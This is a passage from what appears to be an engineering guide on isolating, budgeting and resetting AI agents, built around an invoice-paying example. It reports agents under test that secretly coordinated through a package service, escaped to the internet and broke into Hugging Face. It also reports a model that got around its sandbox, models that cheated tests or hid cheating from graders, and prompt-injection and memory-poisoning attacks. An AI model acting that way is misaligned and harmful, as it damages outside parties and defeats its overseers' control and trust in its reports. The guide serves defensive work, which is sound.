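A full virtual machine starts more slowly than a container, and it can fail to start. In the first version of Cowork, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so a failed start left the user without a working agent. Anthropic moved the agent's loop outside and kept only code execution inside, so the agent can now help the user diagnose the failure. It also moved locally installed connectors outside, because some of them have to work with other programs on the computer. The virtual machine no longer isolates those connectors, and Anthropic leaves administrators to decide which ones to allow.

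Isolation also limits what a company's own security team can see, because the software that monitors the company's computers for attacks can't see into the virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve logs of what happened, but Anthropic concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

A virtual machine suits people who can't evaluate commands, because its boundary doesn't depend on their judgement. Stripped-down versions called microVMs avoid much of the delay. Wang and Zheng put the delay at about 100 milliseconds for one called Firecracker. Although they built a lighter sandbox, they recommend a microVM where potentially hostile customers share hardware.

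### Controlling where data can go

If code in a sandbox can connect to any address, it can send out any data the sandbox contains. Egress control restricts those connections, usually by blocking direct internet access and sending all traffic through a proxy, a program that checks each destination against an allowlist.

Data sent to a destination on an allowlist can still reach an attacker, though Anthropic used to think of an allowlist as a list of safe places. Cowork's allowlist included Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to work. An outsider then reported that a malicious file in the user's folder could get Claude to upload other files from the folder to an attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy let the upload through because the destination was approved, so the data left even though the virtual machine was working as intended.

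Anthropic fixed this with a second proxy that passes a request to its service only if the request carries the token issued to that virtual machine, so an upload to somebody else's account fails. The company also now treats each allowlist entry as permission to use every function at that address. For the invoice agent, allowing the bank's address could also allow adding payees, raising limits and downloading statements, unless the agent's credential rules them out. File-sharing services are especially risky entries because they are designed to pass data from one person to another.

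A sandbox can also restrict what an agent does at an address. A web request specifies an action, such as fetching or sending, and a path that identifies the function at the address. Wang and Zheng's Sandlock can filter on both, so the invoice company could let its agent fetch purchase orders but not change them. Most web traffic is encrypted, however, and Sandlock can apply these rules to it only if the program inside accepts a special certificate that lets the sandbox read the traffic. Otherwise, it can restrict only the destination. Even filtering by action and path might not have been enough for Cowork, because uploads to the user's account and to an attacker's account can use the same function.

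Someone also has to review the list periodically. Anthropic points out that the operator of a remote tool can change how it behaves after a customer has approved it, whereas a company can inspect a locally installed tool and keep it at a fixed version.

### When the harmful request comes from the user

The strongest argument for egress control is a February 2026 exercise at Anthropic in which Claude Code sent out confidential credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic's defences against prompt injection rely heavily on what the user wants, and here the instructions came from an employee who had been deceived. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same.

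Claude Code's standard sandbox blocks network access by default, which would have stopped the transfer unless the user had made an exception. But the sandbox lets programs read files fairly freely, so it needs an extra rule to stop the agent from reading the credentials file.

After the exercise, staff shared the working instructions on Slack, the company's messaging system, to discuss them. Somebody then remembered that some internal agents read Slack, so the staff added a unique piece of text to the discussion that would help them notice if an agent picked it up. A company investigating a hostile email to its invoice agent should take similar care not to forward it to a mailbox that another agent reads.

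### How OpenAI's test agents reached Hugging Face

In July 2026 a much larger isolation failure harmed another company. OpenAI was testing how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype, could find and exploit security flaws. Each agent ran in its own container with no direct internet connection. But agents often need to install software packages, so OpenAI ran a package service called Artifactory on its internal network. The service could fetch packages from outside that network, and many containers shared a login to it.

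According to OpenAI's technical report, agents in training began leaving one another notes in the package service in May. In late June, agents under test gained administrator control of the service, and on 4 July it failed under their heavy use. OpenAI took it offline, stopped giving new research work the shared login, blocked the weaknesses it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. A day later, agents were reaching the internet through a different flaw in the service. The network controls had blocked one agent's direct attempt to reach the internet but left the route through the service open.

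*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the package service as a message board and about 700 joined the attack that followed. OpenAI had meant to isolate these agents completely from one another. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, the makers of the package service had not tried to stop its users from communicating.

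Some of the test's tasks were impossible, and the agents looked for other ways to pass. They turned to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, for information about the test. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 workers in the system that serves Hugging Face's datasets, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used the account of another company's customer to store material. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data. One of OpenAI's monitoring tools had raised an alarm in June, but the staff on call decided the tests could continue.

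### What the incident shows about building a boundary

OpenAI had blocked the agents' direct access to the internet but let them contact a service that had its own access. Anyone isolating an agent should therefore list every system the sandbox can contact, and then every system those can contact in turn. For the invoice company, the list might include a server for software updates, a program that converts PDFs and a shared drive for logs. If two runs can both write to the shared drive, they aren't isolated from each other.

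OpenAI also concluded that protective layers must be independent. Suppose a sandbox and the network barrier around it each fail against one serious attempt in 100. If the failures are independent, both fail in one attempt in 10,000. But if a single stolen password can switch off both layers, the second adds very little protection. OpenAI's new design therefore tries to stop a compromised program or service from changing the network rules that confine it.

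Anthropic also draws a lesson about homemade software from its own products, where the hypervisor, gVisor and the filter on requests to the kernel held up, but the allowlist proxy it wrote itself let data out. Unlike a newly written proxy, well-known isolation software has survived years of attacks by capable people, which is a good reason to buy or reuse it.

The July incident complicates this advice, because Artifactory is an established commercial product. A long track record is reassuring mainly when the software has withstood attacks while doing the same job, which here was keeping hostile users apart. Even specialised isolation software has undiscovered flaws. *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's strongest models later escaped from microVMs in deliberate tests, which led the company to send fixes to gVisor, Docker's open-source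 project and the Linux kernel, among others. OpenAI used enormous computing resources for those tests. The sandbox around a small company's invoice agent probably won't face a comparable effort soon, but the company should install such fixes promptly.

### What it implies for ordinary agents

OpenAI had removed some safeguards to measure the full ability of its models. The agents lacked the filters against dangerous hacking, the instructions and the automated reviewer that OpenAI uses in its products. One of the two models was a prototype that the company never intended to release. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October 2026, adds that models in development may not have finished their safety training.

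In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and harness from its coding product could make the models more than a hundred times less likely to compromise systems outside their task. Its automated reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. The incident is therefore poor evidence of how often a released product doing office work would attack another company.

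Ordinary agents still need isolation. OpenAI tested these safeguards on a failure it already understood, and they may work less well against one that nobody has seen. Even a small fraction of a large group of agents can do harm. One percent of 700 agents is seven, and in July a single agent posted 14 stolen logins for the others to use. Models can also get around their sandboxes outside hacking tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model in limited internal use that did so to publish a research result, where earlier models had given up.

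The weakness in the package service was also independent of the missing safeguards. An attacker who took control of a well-behaved agent through prompt injection could have used the same route.

### What OpenAI changed

On 20 July OpenAI began requiring a microVM for all work in the affected research environment. It also blocked outgoing connections at first, and later removed the package service. Its new design puts high-risk code behind two separate layers of network control, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding infrastructure.

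OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) acknowledges that the isolation work brought "great cost and delays" to the company's research. At that time, a significant number of jobs involving its upcoming Astra model were still on hold because they didn't yet meet the new standard, under which no single compromise should be enough to open a path to the internet.

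The boundary failed again a month later, on 20 September, when a research model used a badly configured server to get online during training. OpenAI paused its most important training until 1 October. Since then it has trained its frontier (most capable) models without live internet access. They search and browse a stored copy of the web instead. Constantin reports that some outside connections remain because OpenAI needs them to run and observe its tests. On 9 October Anthropic cut live internet access from all its internal evaluations.

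OpenAI doesn't claim that its tightened safeguards are unbreakable, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). California is also suing the company over at least 80 incidents in which, the state alleges, its agents escaped from test environments.

A stored copy of the web works for training because the pages don't have to be up to date. The invoice agent has to read new email and make real payments, so its company can't take the whole job offline. The company can still copy each email into an isolated environment, where the code that opens it can run without a connection.

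### An arrangement for the invoice agent

The invoice company should use a small virtual machine that it throws away after each invoice, with no shared folders and no network. The session that reads the email would run its code there, separately from the session that pays. One invoice would go through these steps:

1. The harness, which runs on a company server outside the sandbox, collects an email and starts a new microVM.
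2. The harness copies the email and its attachments into the microVM. Any script the model writes to read them runs there.
3. The harness takes out an invoice number, a supplier number and an amount, checks that each has the expected form, and deletes the microVM.
4. The paying session, which can't run code, compares the three values with the purchase order and asks for the payment.
5. The harness checks the request against the scope record and sends it to the bank.

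The attachments come from strangers, so it is worth running the agent in a microVM, which has its own kernel. At 100 milliseconds a start, this adds only about 20 seconds a day. A container with gVisor would be a reasonable substitute if the company's hosting provider doesn't offer microVMs. An operating-system sandbox would be a poor choice because nobody is at the machine to judge exceptions. Giving the agent access to chosen folders would add risk for no benefit, since it doesn't need to keep files between invoices.

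Wang and Zheng recommend the same division of work, with no network access for the stage that reads untrusted material. They also warn that a sandbox limits a stage's actions but not the output it passes on. Output restricted to three short values in a fixed format leaves little room for a hidden instruction.

Only the harness connects to other systems, namely the mailbox, the model's provider, the purchasing system and the bank. Each connection should allow only the functions the job needs. Before the run starts, the company should install the software the scripts need, so that no microVM has to contact a package service.

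The harness then becomes the most sensitive part of the setup, because it holds the credentials and the company wrote some of it. Going by Anthropic's experience, it is also the part most likely to have a serious flaw. The company should keep it small and use an established proxy for the allowlist. Before the harness handles real money, somebody who didn't write it should review the code.

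## Limiting how long an agent runs and how much it spends

A scope record and a sandbox restrict what an agent can reach, but the agent can still do a permitted action too many times or for too long. The invoice agent might waste a little money by spending all night trying to read a damaged attachment, or a lot by sending a hundred wrong payments that each fit its scope record. The company therefore needs limits on time, quantity and spending as well.

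### Kinds of limit and who enforces them

| Limit | Possible setting for the invoice agent | Enforced by |
|---|---|---|
| Clock time | Ten minutes an invoice, four hours a run | Scheduling software, which ends the process |
| Steps | 30 tool calls an invoice | Harness |
| Tokens | 500,000 an invoice | Harness, with a monthly limit at the model's provider |
| Money | €2,000 a payment, €50,000 a day | Harness and bank |
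| Rate | One payment a minute | Harness |
| Parallel copies | One run at a time | Scheduling software |

Tokens here are the short pieces of text that providers count to measure and charge for a model's work. They are unrelated to the access tokens that serve as passwords.

Each limit catches a problem the others can miss. A time limit ends a run that hangs waiting for a reply, which a step limit would miss because the agent is taking no steps. A step limit stops a fast loop, which can make hundreds of calls in ten minutes. A token limit controls cost, which grows faster than the number of steps because the model rereads the whole conversation at each step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the model reads about 210,000 tokens over 20 steps and about 820,000 over 40. Many providers charge less for repeated text, but a long, aimless run is still expensive.

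Running copies of an agent in parallel multiplies every other limit. Three copies with a daily cap of €50,000 each can spend €150,000 a day, so the harness should keep one shared total for all of them.

The agent must not be able to raise its own limits. An agent with one step left and an invoice still unpaid could give itself ten more steps to finish the task, and an attacker who had taken control of the agent would also want more steps. The company should keep the limit settings and the usage counters outside the sandbox, where none of the agent's credentials can change them. If the agent needs a larger budget, it can ask a person to grant one.

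An agent that starts helper agents can exceed its budget if each helper gets a fresh one, so helpers should draw on the budget of the agent that started them. OpenAI trains its most capable models to start a small number of helpers and share out the work. A restart can also give an agent a larger budget. If the harness keeps the day's total only in its working memory and crashes at noon, the agent starts the afternoon with another €50,000. This is one reason to set the daily cap at the bank as well.

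### The largest loss the limits allow

Together, the limits put a ceiling on what the company can lose through bad payments in a day:

loss ≤ the smaller of (payment cap × payments per minute × minutes to stop) and (total cap)

The minutes to stop start at the first wrong payment and end when payments cease, so they include the time before anybody notices. If that takes 30 minutes, at €2,000 a payment and one payment a minute, the first term is €60,000, but the daily cap limits the loss to €50,000. If the company can stop the agent within 15 minutes, the first term falls to €30,000, which is then the most it can lose.

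Slowing the agent to one payment every two minutes would have the same effect as halving the time it takes to stop it. This would cause almost no delay, because the agent normally handles only about 25 invoices an hour. Lowering the daily cap is harder because ordinary invoices already come to about €40,000 a day, so a cap of €45,000 would hold up genuine payments on busy days.

The daily cap doesn't limit the total loss from a problem that continues unnoticed. If the agent pays a dishonest supplier €900 every working day, it stays well below all of these limits, but after a month the company has lost about €20,000. The formula also covers only money, so it doesn't limit the harm from a leaked price list.

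### How success falls as tasks get longer

The company must also decide how large a task to hand over at once. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model based on METR's test results. Suppose an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, however far it has got. Its chance of success then halves over every fixed length of work, much as a radioactive sample decays:

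S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

An agent's 50% time horizon, h, is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The longest task it can complete at a chosen success rate p is h × log₂(1/p). If h is 8 hours, the agent can complete tasks of up to about 2.6 hours at 80% success, but only up to about 7 minutes at 99%. At 99.9%, the limit is about a tenth of that, or 42 seconds.

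The formula would apply to a single large job, such as reconciling a year of supplier accounts, where an early mistake can spoil everything that follows. A run of 100 invoices is 100 short tasks, so the formula doesn't imply that the invoice agent gets worse as the morning goes on.

One would expect a constant failure rate if a long task were a chain of small steps that must all succeed, with no chance to repair an earlier error. The model fitted METR's results about as well as METR's own curve, although it has one adjustable number per agent instead of two. It also predicts that an agent's 80% horizon will be 0.32 times its 50% horizon, which is close to the ratio of 0.25 that METR measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (15 minutes and 59 minutes).

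Ord has since changed his mind, and in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) he accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton that lets the failure rate rise or fall during a task. Hamilton's version can be written as S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k), where k = 1 gives the constant rate and a smaller k gives a falling one. For every model Hamilton examined, k was significantly below 1, usually about 0.6. Agents therefore do better than the original formula predicts on tasks longer than their horizon and worse on shorter ones.

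OpenAI's figures for its own research work fit this revision. If the failure rate is constant, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. EconoTimes reported a 46% success rate for October's two-to-four-hour tasks, which would imply 21% for tasks twice as long. The actual estimate was 35%, closer to the 31% that a k of 0.6 gives. March's figures show the same pattern. This is a rough check, since researchers may give agents different kinds of work when the tasks are longer.

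The difference matters most for short, routine jobs. Suppose a clerk takes three minutes to process an invoice, and an agent with an 8-hour horizon for such work processes 200 a day. The constant rate gives 99.6% success, or about one failure a day. With k at 0.6, success is 96.8%, or six or seven failures a day, and the longest task with 99% success shrinks from 7 minutes to about 25 seconds. But METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and puts the 99% horizon about 20 times higher, so Ord calls horizons at that level "deeply uncertain". A company would learn more by counting the errors in its agent's first thousand invoices.

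Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks and found another irregularity. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for the systems. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time people take. Splitting a 20-minute job into two-minute pieces may therefore help much less than either formula suggests.

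### The latest horizons

METR updated its measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If this means that models succeed half the time on tasks that take a person 40 hours, the constant-rate formula gives 80% success on tasks of up to about 13 hours and 99% on tasks of up to about 35 minutes.

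A horizon reported as a single number can be very uncertain. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model obtained the expected answer without solving the problem. METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considered neither figure robust. A company that checks only whether its agent reports success would also be counting cheating as success.

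The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a consistent error in them as large as the usual difference between two people could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For a 40-hour horizon, that is a range of about 17 to 92 hours. The horizons' doubling time was much less sensitive, changing by under 10% in every variation.

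Horizons are also shorter in real work than in tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's data with companies' records of their own work. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam used scores on another index to extend METR's chart, so the exact ratios are somewhat uncertain. The direction is still believable, because METR itself describes its tasks as cleaner than most paid work, with complete instructions and results that software can score. A manager who reads that an agent can do a week's work should not give it a week of accounts without checking its work along the way.

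### Long tasks and impossible tasks

Task length explains only part of why agents fail. METR found that, on tasks close to its time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. Its results varied between attempts only on the remaining tasks. More time or more attempts of the same kind would probably not have helped with the tasks it always failed.

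Such tasks can also lead an agent to break its limits. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI examined which ones had used the unauthorised message board. It had given the agents different allowances of reasoning tokens (the text a model writes while working through a problem), some far larger than its products offer. Participation rose with the size of the allowance. Because OpenAI had set the allowances itself, hard tasks taking longer can't fully explain the rise.

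Difficulty also affected which tasks came up on the message board. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed there. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Some of the 198 may just be very hard, but the agents had no known way to finish any of them properly.

The two effects probably reinforce each other. An agent with a large allowance can finish a solvable task and stop, but on an impossible task it can only keep searching, and OpenAI found that its agents turned to more out-of-bounds methods as they went on. Testing agents on both solvable and impossible tasks at each level of effort could separate the effects. If long runs were dangerous only on impossible tasks, it would make sense to cut off only stuck agents, but if they were equally dangerous on solvable tasks,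 every run would need a short limit.

These agents were taking hacking tests without the usual safeguards, but an earlier case began with ordinary office work. In May, during training, OpenAI asked an agent to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files on Google Drive. The agent had no internet access and couldn't open them, so the task was impossible, though OpenAI hadn't intended that. After a long search for a solution, the agent tried to attack the package service to get online. The invoice agent will face the same kind of obstacle whenever a supplier sends a link to an invoice instead of attaching it.

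In July 2026, OpenAI described similar persistence in a general-purpose model built to work alone for very long periods. This was the model that spent an hour finding a way around its sandbox to publish a research result. OpenAI's usual pre-release tests hadn't revealed the behaviour, and the company paused internal access to the model.

OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. Training the model to remember them helped it follow them for longer. The company restored limited access with closer monitoring, and when it gave its account several weeks later, it had seen no further serious attempts to get around the safeguards. The problem seems to come partly from training, so it may be smaller in later models. A company that buys a model can't easily check this, but it can limit how long a stuck agent keeps trying.

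### Letting the agent give up

The scope record already gives the invoice agent safe ways to stop, but the company can undermine them by measuring the agent's work badly. If the company tells the agent to clear the mailbox and judges it by the number of payments, reporting a blocked invoice looks like failure, and the agent has a reason to look for another way to pay it. Raftari also argues that an agent's persistence should depend on its progress, its authority and the risk involved.

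The company shouldn't rely on the agent to recognise that it is stuck. The harness can apply a few simple rules:

1. If the harness refuses a call because it breaks a limit, the agent may not try it again. A second attempt ends work on that invoice.
2. If a call fails because of a connection error, the agent may retry it three times, with a longer wait each time.
3. If ten calls pass without progress, the harness ends work on that invoice.
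4. Whenever a rule or a budget ends the work, the harness marks the invoice as blocked, records the reason and moves to the next one.

The first two rules treat refusals and faults differently because a timeout may clear by itself, while a refusal is a decision. The third rule needs a definition of progress that doesn't depend on the agent's opinion. For an invoice, the harness could count finding the order number, identifying the supplier, matching the amount and submitting the payment as progress, but not opening the same attachment again.

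A rule that ended an attempt after ten minutes without progress would probably have stopped OpenAI's long-running model before it got around its sandbox, provided the harness didn't count the search itself as progress. Such a rule is hard to write for open-ended research, because a failed experiment may be useful and a good idea may come after hours of apparently wasted effort. It is much easier to write for processing invoices, because a clerk can say in advance what each stage should produce.

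The company should base the limit on calls on the agent's past runs. If the agent needs fewer than 12 calls for nearly all the invoices it processes successfully, a limit of 30 leaves plenty of room. The company should then track how many invoices are blocked. Ten a day is a reasonable number for a clerk to handle, but 60 would mean that the rules are too strict or that the agent gives up too easily.

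### When tight limits do harm

A budget that is too small makes a capable agent look incapable. METR checks whether models had enough tokens before it accepts their results, because an agent that runs out halfway through a task hasn't shown what it can do. A company that sets a low limit may see many unfinished tasks and wrongly conclude that the model is poor, after paying for all the work lost when the agents were stopped.

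If a time limit stops an agent partway through a task, the result can be worse than if the agent had never started. Suppose the harness sends a payment at 11:59 and the four-hour limit ends the run before the harness marks the invoice as paid. The afternoon run finds the invoice still marked unpaid and pays it again.

Two precautions prevent most of this. The company can set an early limit, after which the agent finishes its current invoice but starts no more, and a final limit some minutes later that stops all work. It can also give each payment a reference made from the supplier and invoice numbers, and have the harness refuse any payment that reuses one. The harness should record the reference before it sends the payment. If the harness crashes between those steps, a clerk may have to check whether the payment went out, but the agent won't pay twice.

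If a limit stops an agent halfway through a large change, such as moving supplier records to a new system, each system may hold only some of the records. The agent should work on a copy and switch over only when the copy is complete, or divide the job into stages that somebody can check. Either method makes an interruption much less harmful and a restart practical.

Some work requires long runs. OpenAI used its long-running model to disprove the Erdős unit distance conjecture, an old problem in geometry. By September 2026, OpenAI's agents could carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An hourly limit would have made much of that work impossible, and long tasks will become more common if agents keep becoming able to handle longer ones.

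Long runs are easiest to justify when the agent can't do much damage. An agent that searches for a proof in a sealed sandbox can run for days, and the main risk is the computing bill, which a token budget can cap. The invoice agent can move €2,000 a minute, and its work divides naturally into pieces of a few minutes. A longer run would add almost nothing, so the company can keep its time limit short.

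## Resetting agents between tasks

A time limit ends a run, but the next run can start with whatever the last one left behind. Suppose that on Monday the invoice agent accepts a false email saying a supplier wants copies of all payment confirmations sent to a new address. If the agent saves this as a note about the supplier, Tuesday's run will read the note and may act on it. A reset ends the session and starts again from a known clean state, but it removes a fault only if it clears the place where the fault is stored, which in this case is the agent's saved notes.

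### What a reset can clear

An agent keeps its state in four places. The first is its working context, the text the model is working from, which includes its instructions and everything it has read in the session. The second is stored memory, the notes the agent saves for later sessions. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers add this memory because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once and keeps little or nothing between sessions. The third is the agent's machine, which holds files and running programs, and the fourth is its credentials, which give it access to other systems.

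| What the reset clears | Faults it removes | Example for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Working context | Fading instructions, mistaken assumptions, hostile text | The agent misreads one invoice's currency and repeats the mistake on later ones |
| Stored memory | False or outdated facts, planted instructions | A note tells it to copy payment confirmations to a stranger |
| Files and processes | Altered settings, half-finished work, stuck programs | A script hangs on a damaged attachment and slows the machine |
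| Credentials | Leaked access, access that outlasts its purpose | Somebody has copied the credential for submitting payments |

People often deal with a confused agent by opening a new chat, which clears only the working context. Discarding a container clears the files inside it, but a copied credential still works from another computer. Anthropic lists several things that can survive a session: the product's memory, instruction files that Claude reads at startup, users' folders, and the working directories of scheduled agents. The invoice company should make a similar list of everything a new session reads before its first task.

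### How instructions fade in a long context

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) reports on 4,416 trials with 12 models. Each model investigated a simulated computer fault under eight formatting rules. Three rules required something, such as an incident number in every response, and five forbade something, such as bullet points. Some trials added descriptions of 20 tools, about 10,000 tokens. Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points 73% of the time at turn 5 but 33% at turn 16, while it included the incident number every time. A supervisor who checked only for the incident number would have missed the violations.

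Three of the four models with detailed records showed this pattern, and the fourth, Gemma 4 31B, hardly broke a rule. The amount of text predicted failures, but the number of turns by itself did not. Gamage suggests repeating the rules during a session and limiting its length. But formatting rules are only a stand-in for rules such as a ban on changing bank details, which might lose their effect more slowly or not at all.

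*Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) found nearly the opposite within single responses. Models almost always obeyed bans on commas or particular words, but often forgot to end with a required phrase after working through a maths problem. This makes it hard to predict which rules a model will forget. OpenAI said in July 2026 that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs, but it gave no figures, so the remark doesn't settle the question.

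Clearing the context halfway through a task can make things worse. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tested nine models on chains of dependent steps, such as keeping several account balances up to date. Each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about 36% with the full history, and by about 50% with a shortened history and some facts carried forward. Most of these models were small or old, so the figures probably don't describe current agents. Still, it makes sense to reset between tasks, when there is little worth keeping. Invoice processing suits this well because the agent needs almost nothing from one invoice to process the next.

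### Instructions planted in memory

In memory poisoning, an attacker gets an agent to save a false fact or an instruction, which the agent then loads in later sessions. Anthropic warns that if an instruction is planted in a file the agent reads at startup, the agent will reload it every time it starts. Companies already try a mild version for advertising. Microsoft (2026) found more than 50 prompts from 31 companies hidden behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Each prompt was an instruction to the user's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first.

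*MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives an example close to the invoice agent's work. An attacker's document for a new supplier describes a temporary payment procedure, valid until 30 June. The agent saves the payment details without the date, and in July it sends money to an obsolete account. Across 310 cases and 24 combinations of model, harness and memory software, the harmful content stayed in memory 84% of the time and led to the harmful result 50% of the time. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and Minnich, 2026) found all five memory systems it tested vulnerable.

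The most useful measurements for this company come from *Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026), which simulated an office assistant that pays invoices over 60 sessions. For each of six models, documents from outside contained 150 planted items, such as a false bank account for a supplier. With no defence, the planted items later caused a wrong action in 2% of cases for Claude Haiku 5.5, 43% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 93% for Llama 4 Maverick. Most of the difference came from what each model saved.

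Motwani then tested provenance, the recording of where each memory came from. When the models were shown that a memory came from an outside document, the rate of wrong actions fell to 0–1% for four of them, but was still 15% for GPT-6.1 Terra and 67% for Llama. In a third version, the harness blocked untrusted memories from triggering a payment unless the user confirmed it. No planted item then succeeded on five of the models. About 5% succeeded on Llama, all because they were approved by the simulated user, who approved one bad request in ten.

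The defence also interrupts legitimate work, because real suppliers send new bank details by email too. Even with no attack, the agents completed only 86% of requests correctly without involving the user, down from between 89% and 100%. The user had to confirm or supply each outside fact only once, so a company with stable suppliers would get fewer questions over time. The planted texts were simple, and a determined attacker would probably do better, especially if a tired clerk had to confirm the facts.

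Expiry dates limit how long a planted item can stay in an agent's memory. In Motwani's setup, untrusted memories expired after 20 sessions, which also removed some genuine supplier details that nobody had confirmed.

A person can also review the memory, preferably someone who doesn't normally work with the agent, much as banks make staff take leave so that someone else sees their work. But removing bad entries can also remove good ones. When Chen and colleagues had agents repair their poisoned memories, the agents removed the harmful content in 86% of cases, but did so without losing good memories in only 56%. Recording where each memory came from makes bad entries easier to find. In Motwani's tests, between 67% and 93% of the planted items that agents had saved remained after a clean-up without these records, and none remained when the records were available. Motwani didn't measure how many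 genuine memories were also removed.

The simplest defence is a clean baseline, a copy of the agent's memory that a person has approved and the agent can't change. Every session starts from that copy. The agent writes proposed additions to a separate list, and a clerk decides which ones to add to the baseline.

### A reset in order

A full reset of the invoice agent goes through six steps:

1. **Stop at a safe point.** The harness gives the agent no new invoices and lets it finish the current one. If the harness has already sent a payment, it waits for the bank's answer.
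2. **Save a short handover.** The harness lists which invoices are paid, blocked or waiting.
3. **Discard the environment.** The company's scheduling software ends the session and deletes its context, files and processes. If somebody suspects an attack, they first save a copy where no other agent will read it.
4. **Restore from a known image.** An image is a saved copy of the software and its settings. The company has checked this one, and the agent has no way to change it.
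5. **Issue new credentials.** The company cancels the old ones and gives the new session its own.
6. **Verify the starting state.** Before the first invoice, the harness checks that the image, the scope record and the memory match the approved versions. It also checks that an old credential no longer works and that the sandbox can't reach the internet.

The agent receives new credentials only after the clean image is in place, because a program left over from the old session could otherwise copy them. Anthropic expects wider use of classifiers that inspect what an agent loads at startup. These classifiers would belong in the last step.

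The payment references and the day's spending total have to persist through the reset, so the harness should store them and its logs outside the part it resets.

### How a handover carries the fault across

When an agent runs out of room in its context, it usually writes a summary and continues from that, which engineers call compaction. The summary often leaves out the rules the agent was given.

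Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, had agents rebuild existing programs under three rules, including a ban on using the internet. On average, the first summary left out about one of the three rules and the tenth left out about two, even though the agents were explicitly told to include constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.5 rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.7. The newer models' scores hardly changed with how often they had to summarise, so a company that tracked only finished work could easily miss the omitted rules.

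Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions. Summaries lost 6% of users' instructions about what to build, but 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often work out from its files what it is building, but an instruction such as "Don't touch the supplier register" may exist only in the conversation.

Models are more likely to break a rule when a summary drops it. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models rules such as a $100 limit on purchases and later asked them to break those rules. The models never did so while the full rule was in view, but after one summary they broke the rules 30% of the time. There were no violations when the summary kept the rule. Violations rose far more for company rules than for general safety norms, such as protecting personal data, which models have learned in training. Chen used very short summaries, and violations were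 rarer with longer ones.

*The Missing Boundary* (2026) reports a similar contrast on tasks that were especially likely to produce violations. Agents never crossed a boundary when the summary kept the limits, but crossed one 87% of the time when it left them out.

Telling a model to keep the safety rules in its summary may not be enough. In Chen's *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 had this instruction, but only 53% of the rules remained after one round of summarising and 10% after five. Chen then left the rules out of the summary and reinserted their original wording afterwards, which took about 47 tokens and brought violations back to zero. The invoice company can do the same by loading the signed scope record every time the agent starts.

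Handing an agent's history to its replacement can also pass on a mistake. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) found that all the agents it tested showed some tendency to move away from their assigned goals over long runs. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models in *Inherited Goal Drift*. Each model ran a simulated investment fund and was told to maximise profit, while messages urged it to cut emissions instead. The newer models kept to their goal for 30 steps. But when they were given the history of an older model that had abandoned the goal, several continued to depart from it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. The effect was different in a simulated emergency room, so it may depend heavily on the task.

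An agent may also have a reason to write a misleading handover. OpenAI's investigation of the July incident found that models sometimes tried to hide cheating from automated graders, in some cases by misusing compaction. The attempts didn't alter the logs that OpenAI's monitors used.

For these reasons, the harness should write the invoice agent's handover from the harness's own log. Each line needs only an invoice number, a status, a payment reference and a reason chosen from a fixed list. A free-text field could carry a sentence from a hostile email into the next session. Longer work, such as investigating a dispute, needs notes in prose. In that case, the agent should start the new session by reading the original instructions, then treat the notes as claims to check.

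### How often to reset

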